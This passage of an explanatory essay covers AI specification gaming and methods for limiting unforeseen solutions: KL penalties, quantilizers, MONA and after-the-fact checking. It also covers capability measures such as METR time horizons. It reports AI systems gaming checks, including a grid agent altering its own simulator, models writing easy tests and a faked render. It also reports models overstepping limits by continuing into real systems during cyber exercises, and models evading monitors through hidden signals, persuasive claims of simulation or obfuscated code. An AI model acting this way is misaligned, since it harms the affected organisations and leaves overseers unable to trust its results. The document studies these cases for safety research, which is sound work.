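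The reasoning is simple. As long as a neglected attribute is above its minimum, the system can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. If the process settles down at all, it settles with every neglected attribute at its minimum. The theorem goes further and shows that people can end up arbitrarily badly off. It depends on these assumptions:

1. People always prefer more of each attribute.
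2. The attributes compete for limited resources.
3. The objective omits at least one attribute and never changes.
4. The system keeps optimising until it gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score.
5. Any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad, for example because people value each further gain in an attribute less and less.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

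The second and fourth assumptions are the easiest to question. A new technology can raise several attributes at once by making resources go further, and most real systems stop long before they reach the best possible score. The tokamak network met its objective without destroying the machine. The theorem therefore identifies a danger of optimising a fixed objective very strongly, but we can't use it to predict how soon the losses would begin.

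Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep benefiting from a system if they regularly update its objective to cover what matters most at the time. This works only if the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, so the risk from an incomplete objective depends partly on speed.

### Catastrophe from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why giving a highly capable system the wrong objective could be much worse than giving it none. Random actions are usually harmless. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there. But a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it, and most arrangements of the world would be terrible for people.

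Their practical example is an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down parts of itself when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Its scores improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows.

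Marklund and colleagues then calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective would need to be safe. In their simplest case, a fraction q of all outcomes is safe, a fraction p is achievable, and people want the agent's outcome to be safe with probability at least s. The objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))] bits.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is achievable, and people would accept even odds of safety. The formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is much larger. Describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and an objective might need to cover millions or billions of safe outcomes because most would be unachievable.

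This estimate is less certain than the proof. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar outcomes. In an extension, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help. But they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. People routinely apply a few principles to new situations, and a model that learned to do this well would need far less information.

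### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, several AI models caused real damage during tests that were not supposed to allow it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

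The models behaved differently from one another once they were online. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised that the systems were real. It may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

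In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought this was too generous. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

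The models' ability to break into systems was foreseen, since the exercises existed to measure it. Their methods were also mostly ordinary. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic had also seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models.

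Anthropic did not foresee how severe this behaviour could become when several familiar circumstances came together. It had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. This surprise was less exotic than Move 37, and it suggests that a system doesn't need brilliant new methods to cause harm its makers failed to anticipate.

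The open connection doesn't explain every case from that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it can't protect people from a model whose work requires internet access.

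### Errors that people find and fix

A sceptic can reply that these are ordinary specification errors, which engineers notice and correct as they do with any new machine. The tokamak team needed only to remove some coils. The wedding parties harmed nobody, and Sumner stopped Claude's empty placeholders within hours by changing its instructions. Marklund and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that most published cases of reward hacking are benign and that people can usually patch a particular failure once they know about it.

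Some people argue that nobody can list every failure in advance, so developers can only patch a failure after it first occurs. This works well when the first occurrence does little damage. Suppose one loophole in 1,000 leads to damage that nobody can repair, and people discover loopholes only when a system exploits them. After 100 discoveries, there is about a 10% chance that at least one caused irreparable damage. After 1,000, the chance is 63%. Nobody knows the real proportion, which may be zero for a system that can't affect much. But a long record of successful repairs is weak evidence that it's zero for a system that controls a power grid.

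People also have to notice the failure. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 exercise records and missed the incident.

A repair may also be only partial. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is progress, though the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is unsure how concerning the remaining 30% is.

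The objection is strongest for systems that people can test cheaply, watch closely and switch off without much loss. The tokamak project met all three conditions. Whether future systems will meet them depends partly on how quickly they act.

### Harm from speed alone

Wiener thought speed alone could do harm, and he compared slow human oversight to driving a car. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before they can stop, even if they know what a car does and what a wall is.

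He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory would do what people expected, and the loss would come from the delay in stopping it. In the simplest case, the loss equals the rate of damage multiplied by the time people take to respond. If a system makes one costly mistake an hour and its owner notices after a week, it will have made 168 mistakes, while a system that works 100 times as fast will have made 16,800.

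Wiener also worried about bad objectives. A machine trained on war games might win "on points" while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including national survival. There the objective is wrong, and speed removes the chance to correct it. The bottle factory's objective would have been fine if production had stopped six months earlier, so more time to react would have prevented the damage.

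### Faster attacks by familiar means

Recent cyberattacks are the best real example of harm from AI doing human work faster. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had become faster and more persistent, and could work at a larger scale for less money. They were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel". Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attackers delegating more of the work to machines.

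Familiar attacks can still become much more dangerous if attackers can launch more of them. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, going from 100 attempts to 5,000 raises the chance of a break-in from about 10% to more than 99%.

When attackers work faster, defenders also have less time for repairs. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and an organisation takes 14 to install the repair, which leaves 16 days to spare. If attackers now need only one day, the same organisation is exposed for 13 days.

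People had foreseen this harm, but their accurate forecast did not prevent the rise in attacks. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks up to 2027, mainly by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency's head, Richard Horne, gave a similar warning in early November 2026. Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now exploit at scale.

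Speed helps defenders too. Horne said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had repaired more than 1,000 in a month. But defenders have to repair flaws without breaking the system, a constraint attackers don't have. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that attacks would therefore probably grow.

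The finding about novelty may also go out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, whose designers had not planted a flaw in it. The NCSC called this a significant step up in capability. The attackers of autumn 2026 were using known weaknesses, but AI models may still be able to find unknown ones.

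None of these attacks was a catastrophe. The argument from speed also depends on the claim that familiar harms could become catastrophic if they happened at a large enough scale or all at once. That is plausible for power grids or hospitals, where people can cope with a few failures at a time but not hundreds. It's less plausible where damage is easy to reverse and defenders can speed up as much as attackers.

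### Human review falls behind

Review adds its own delay, which grows if AI agents act faster than reviewers can check their actions. Suppose an organisation's reviewers can check 100 actions a day and its agents take 120. The backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 7,300 after a year. An action taken that day would wait 73 days for review, even though the agents are only 20% faster than the reviewers and may never do anything unusual.

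Security agencies in the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warn that problems are harder to spot when AI agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Defenders can also run short of help. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms can't keep up with the rise in attacks, although others disagree that there is a shortage.

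After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs that a model had reached the internet. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for a closer look, and Anthropic used Claude to read those. At one minute per record, reading them would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work.

Automated review is fast enough to keep up with AI work, but it can fail in ways nobody anticipated. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's persuasive claim that its environment was simulated. Other monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. An organisation that replaces human reviewers with automated ones, as the software firm with the doubled output did, therefore has to consider whether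 the new reviewers fail in ways nobody has yet seen.

### What defenders can list in advance

The two views lead people to prepare different lists.

| | If AI mainly speeds up known harms | If AI finds unforeseen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| **What defenders can list** | Known attacks and the weaknesses they use | Things they want to protect, such as a reactor or customers' data |
| **What they can't list** | How many attacks will come, and when | Every route by which a system could do damage |
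| **How preparation fails** | Too few people or too little time | The list omits something important |
| **Example** | The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 | The tokamak controller |

If the main danger is speed, defenders can list nearly everything they need to fix and still not finish before an attacker exploits what remains. Organisations already knew they should repair old flaws, for example, and the NCSC had warned them about this for years.

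If the main danger is surprise, a list of outcomes to avoid is more useful than a list of methods. An engineer can require the strain on a tokamak to stay below a limit without imagining which coils a network might use. This only works if somebody remembers to include strain. If there are 50 things worth protecting and designers have a 1% chance of forgetting each one, they will list all 50 only about 60% of the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that a strong enough optimiser may sacrifice whatever they leave out.

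The operator of an electricity grid might need both lists. Attackers could exploit a flaw that the operator had scheduled for repair next month. The operator's own software agent could also loosen the safety limits and alter the simulator meant to reveal the danger. Faster repairs could prevent the first failure but not the second, because the operator would see only good test results.

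## Ways to limit unforeseen solutions, and what they cost

Developers can make an AI system less surprising by keeping its search close to what people already do or understand, but this may prevent it from finding a better drug or a shorter proof. They can instead let the system search freely and check what it finds before anyone uses it.

### Copying people

The simplest restriction is to train a system to imitate people instead of rewarding it for results. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in three computer games, each with a deliberately flawed objective. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but Carey rewarded the agent for how far to the right it was. The agent trained by reinforcement learning stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.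 An imitator trained on 901 recorded human attempts did better at the real task.

A system that imitates people also takes on their limits. A program that only copied human Go players would almost never have played Move 37. Imitation also gives less protection in unfamiliar situations, where the system has no human example to copy and has to guess.

### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is a looser restriction. It lets training move a language model away from its base model but charges for the distance. Training then maximises

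E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here x is a piece of text and r(x) is its reward. The base model writes x with probability π₀(x), and the trained model writes it with probability π(x). E[r(x)] is the average reward of the trained model's text. The KL term is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model shifts toward text that the base model rarely writes. β sets how much the KL term counts against the reward.

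Korbak and Perez (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, training leads a model to produce only whatever output scores highest, much as OpenAI's model kept writing about wedding parties. With the penalty, the ideal result is a model that writes x with probability proportional to π₀(x)e^(r(x)/β). This amounts to updating a belief on evidence, with the base model π₀ as the starting belief and the reward r as the evidence.

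Suppose the base model gives a strange answer 0.1% of the time, and that answer scores 5 points more than the ordinary one. With the penalty weight β set to 2, the trained model gives the strange answer 1.2% of the time. This rises to 13% with β = 1 and 96% with β = 0.5. Raising β suppresses the strange answer whether it is a brilliant idea or a trick.

The penalty fails if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, as explained earlier. It has another weakness, described in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). The base model only predicts what people would do, so in a new situation it can't rule out behaviour that no person would choose, especially if the behaviour follows a simple pattern. Reinforcement learning can then train the agent to switch to that pattern for a one-off penalty and continue it with almost no further penalty. The paper proves that,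 for an idealised predictor, the penalty for switching to a nearly reward-maximising strategy after something unprecedented happens doesn't depend on how long the agent continues. More training data helps only very slowly, by making simple unprecedented events rarer.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher talking to a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They gave the teacher a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply received a safe, neutral score. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently.

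A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a trained model to always do something that its base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the trained model stayed fairly close to its base model but moved much further from human behaviour. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher's to the 10-nat teacher's about 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. This is one small experiment with an odd reward and a harmless result, but it shows that a small KL divergence from the base model is weak evidence of human-like behaviour.

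Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 3% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, though they still expect decently superhuman performance.

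### Choosing at random from the best few

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions a trusted process would take. With q = 0.01, for example, a system could draw 10,000 plans from a model of human behaviour, rank them by its objective and carry out one chosen at random from the top 100.

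The limit on harm takes only a few steps to derive:

1. The trusted process chooses action a with probability p(a), and the action does harm c(a), which is never negative.
2. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best fraction q. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it divides them by q.
3. It therefore chooses any action with probability at most p(a)/q.
4. Its expected harm is at most Σ c(a)p(a)/q, which is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted process.

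This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

The table assumes that scores follow a standard normal distribution and that the trusted process causes a disaster once in a million choices.

| Method | Average score | Chance of disaster, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
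| q = 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| q = 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best of a million | 4.9 | 63% |

The last row assumes that the disastrous action scores highest. A search of a million options has a 63% chance of including that action, and therefore of choosing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 reduces the chance of choosing it to one in 10,000, but loses almost half the possible gain in score.

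A KL budget gives a much weaker guarantee. The same quantilizer has a KL distance of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the trusted process. A system limited only by a budget of 4.6 nats could raise the chance of the disaster from one in a million to about 38%. KL measures an average distance, so a system can stay within its budget and still make one rare action hundreds of thousands of times more likely.

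The bound depends on the trusted process being safe in the situation at hand. Suppose people would cause the disaster once in a million choices, but a model of them gives it a probability of one in a thousand. With q = 0.01, the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. *Embedded Agency* asks how to estimate the expected harm or decide how much risk to accept, and there is no general answer.

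The bound also covers only one choice. A system that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, may well cause one. If harm comes from a combination of two actions and the system quantilizes each separately, the pair can become 10,000 times as likely instead of 100. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. In the second case, the harms and benefits of human behaviour may roughly cancel, but a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

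In all three of Carey's games, quantilizers did better at the real task than reinforcement learning on the flawed objective. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The amount of data may explain the difference, since with q = 0.01 a quantilizer would learn from only about four of the 380 recorded pinball games but from 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings. The bound applied only to the pinball game.

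In a related method, developers often generate n answers and keep the one with the best proxy score. This makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be with a single try. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as n grew, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helps, but not always by much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot control with 75 candidates per choice. The better settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by eight or nine points from 43.8%, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of that gain.

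### Rewarding steps that a person approves of

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for whatever reward follows, even if nobody understands why the step helped. *MONA*, or "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), removes that credit. It scores each step by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing the step's results. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

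Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a version of Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests so that poor code would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on hidden tests.

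In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decision, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

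The researchers think the model in the loan experiment was already inclined not to mention nationality before they trained it with a monitor that penalised such mentions. They once reversed the penalty by accident, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still avoided them. The model may therefore not have learned this behaviour to evade the monitor.

The remaining setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the original results, in which ordinary reinforcement learning led to this trick 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

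MONA depends on the overseer judging a plan in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the hidden signals came back. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as writing code that just prints the answers needed to pass the tests.

MONA can go beyond imitation, because people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. But Farquhar and colleagues say Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it, since nobody could see in advance why the move was good. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

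Published work since then doesn't appear to have tried MONA on anything larger. Heath kept the four-by-four grid but replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best version produced no cheating, but the agent did what the designer wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Training was also hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and longer training might have improved the agent or brought the cheating back.

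### Steps nobody planned

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely look like progress. Someone in a maze who always moves toward the exit may reach a dead end, because the right path first leads away from it. Dharna and colleagues draw on this argument and conclude that strictly following any fixed objective, even a good one, may prevent discoveries. They want systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions".

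A serious objection to MONA is that an overseer who judged each change by its apparent usefulness would probably have rejected the harmful changes that led to success in Lenski's experiments with self-copying programs. Overseers could approve some steps just because they are interesting, but then they would be approving steps whose consequences they can't foresee. A quantilizer is less vulnerable to this objection, because it can still take an odd step if the trusted process sometimes takes one.

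Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, while in the other a central agency decides what they study and share. The controlled society would probably make slow progress, and the free one might publish a better way to build weapons. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that rules that suit a system early on may stop working as it develops, so people have to keep updating them.

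The argument against objectives is weaker when success is easy to define. AlphaGo's only objective was to win, and OpenAI's agents had to prove a precise statement about Navier–Stokes. Both found steps nobody had planned, because they didn't need approval for each one.

### Checking results afterwards

If people can reliably check a result before using it, they have less reason to restrict how an AI system searches for it. The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof however unusual the approach, and a rejected proof harms nobody. Replication and laboratory experiments can provide a similar check on many scientific claims.

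A check has to be very reliable when good results are rare. Suppose a search produces a million designs, ten of which are good, and a test wrongly accepts one bad design in 1,000. The test will pass about 1,000 bad designs along with the ten good ones. Lean works well because it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

The system must also be unable to tamper with the check. Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch found the correct answer to one problem in the computer's memory and altered it to make the problem easier. In another project, Rainbow Teaming, researchers searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, and used a second model to judge the responses. The search found prompts that led the judge to call safe responses unsafe. The researchers reduced the problem by having a judge compare responses instead of scoring each one.

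Training a system to pass a check can make the check less useful. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner detects the code, but if developers then use the scanner's result as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Developers can avoid some of this problem by keeping at least one check out of training.

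Checking works poorly when harm is rare or slow to appear. To be 95% confident that a drug harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, researchers need to observe about 30,000 patients and find no case of that harm. If the harm takes ten years to appear, they also have to follow those patients for ten years. By then a company may have sold the drug to millions of people, or an AI system may have produced hundreds of newer drugs that nobody has followed for that long.

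Rejecting bad solutions after testing them doesn't work if the test itself does the damage. A worse strategy than the tokamak controller's might have broken the machine before anyone could reject it. In such cases people need to restrict the search in advance, though perhaps only part of it. The tokamak team, for example, ruled out only certain coils.

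## How to judge which description fits a given system

It is easier to decide whether AI finds unforeseen solutions or does human work faster if you ask about one system on one task. These questions help:

1. Did its developers train it to copy people or to reach results?
2. How many options does it try before it settles on one?
3. How large is its search space, and how much of that space do people normally use?
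4. Who or what checks the output, and against what?
5. Could skilled people have reached the result within a stated amount of time and effort?
6. Did anyone write down a prediction beforehand?

How a system is trained, how it searches and how its results are checked show how likely a surprise is. Determining whether one has happened requires comparing the result with what people could do and what they expected.

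Dharna and colleagues argue that training on rewards can create new knowledge. They contrast this with interpolation, which means filling the gaps between examples a model has seen. Most strong systems have learned from both human examples and rewards, so it helps to ask which produced the skill in question.

Search can happen during training as well as during use. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes the program's training against itself as millions of "micro discoveries" building on one another. A chatbot that writes a single answer tries only one option, but it may be using a strategy it found over many thousands of attempts in training.

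The size of a system's search space matters less than whether it contains good options that people don't normally consider. A program that picks one of a hospital's 12 existing shift patterns can't produce a new one, but a program that can assign any nurse to any hour might.

The check determines which unusual results are kept. If a translation program earns points for matching a human translator's version, an unusual translation will lose points even if it is better. A chess program only has to win, so it isn't penalized for making an odd move along the way.

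Claims about what people could have done should specify how much time and effort they would have had. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with helping engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". To judge this claim, you would have to know how large a team would have found the work infeasible, and over how many months.

### Surprise in bits

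Where a good model of human behaviour exists, you can measure how unexpected a choice is. If the model gives the choice a probability p, its surprise in bits is

−log₂ p.

A choice that people make half the time has 1 bit of surprise. Google estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play Move 37, which gives it about 13 bits.

Surprise differs from Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which measures how few options are as good as the chosen one. Suppose a Go position has 250 legal moves and one is clearly best. Playing that move takes about 8 bits of optimisation, but its surprise is close to zero if nearly everyone would play it.

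Surprise alone is a poor measure of ingenuity, because random choices also score highly. Suppose people choose one of three sensible moves 96% of the time, each equally often, and spread the other 4% evenly over the remaining 247 legal moves. Their moves average about 2 bits of surprise. A program that picks legal moves at random averages about 12.5 bits, nearly as much as Move 37, though most of its moves are terrible.

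You therefore also need a measure of value, such as how much a move improves the chance of winning. A valuable unforeseen solution scores highly on both surprise and value. Value has to mean what people want, not just what the objective rewards. For example, OpenAI's model that turned every story into a wedding party, which nobody had asked for, would score highly on surprise and on its own reward.

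Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, separate value from novelty and surprise. They define novelty as difference from earlier results and surprise as difference from the expected result. In their example, a player predicts the next card in a game. If every card so far has been different, another new card is novel but expected, while a repeated card is surprising but not novel.

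They also built a search program that predicts where its recent attempts are heading and rewards departures from that prediction. On 60 randomly generated mazes, it found the exit more often, and on average faster, than a program that rewarded only getting closer to the exit. But its predictions were extrapolated from its own past attempts, so a result that departed from them might not have surprised a person.

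The number of bits also depends on which people the model represents. Suppose a model of professional poker players gives an enormous bet a probability of one in 5,000, while a model of all players gives it one in 50, because weak players often bet wildly. The bet then has about 12 bits of surprise under the first model and fewer than 6 under the second.

The measure also changes over time. Silver says that Go players now consider Move 37 reasonable and part of what they know about the game. A model trained on recent games would probably give such a move a higher probability, and therefore fewer bits, than the model Google used in 2016.

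Many fields have no suitable model of human work. AlphaGo's developers had about 30 million positions from human games, but there is no comparable record of human designs for gravitational-wave detectors. For text, a base model can stand in for people, but a long text has a high total surprise even if it is ordinary. A 1,000-token proof in which every token has a probability of one in four has 2,000 bits of surprise. You would have to compare that total with the totals for human proofs of the same theorem.

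### Time horizons

METR states the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns such times into a score for an AI system:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the AI system on each task six times.
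3. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With h = 27 hours and b = 1, a system would have a 90% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 25% chance of completing an 81-hour one.

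Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

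The trend is more certain than any single horizon. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the November tasks are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the earlier data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

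Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

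Despite its name, a time horizon depends on which tasks a system completes, not on how fast it works. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but a slow system with the same successes would have the same horizon.

A time horizon also doesn't show how a system solved its tasks. If one system speeds up a database with the change any experienced engineer would make, and another does it with a technique nobody has seen before, both get the same credit as long as they pass the test. METR's staff look for reward hacking and rescore the runs where they find it. This brings some surprising solutions to light, although the staff are looking for cheating rather than new ideas.

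The scale assigns every task a human completion time, so it is poorly suited to results that people would never have reached. ErnestScribbler points out that METR used a rough estimate for tasks where no human attempt succeeded. If an AI system solves such a task, the estimate could make a result that was out of people's reach look like 20 hours of ordinary work.

The November update included some tasks that called for judgement. In one, AI models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were close to the required standard, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. If METR's researchers also recorded whether each design was new to them, a task like this could reveal an idea they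 hadn't had.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI systems can complete paid freelance projects. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

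Human judges compare the AI system's work with the professional's and choose one of three ratings:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It is as good, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third rating. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

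The judges need to be people. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. It made a crude 3D model, then produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

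The automation rate doesn't separate work that matches the professional's from work that surpasses it. If 40 of 100 projects pass, the rate is 40% whether they are all merely acceptable or all better than anything the judges have seen. Publishing the third rating separately would help, but better work may still be conventional. A cleaner logo or a smoother animation can beat the professional's version without any idea that would surprise a designer.

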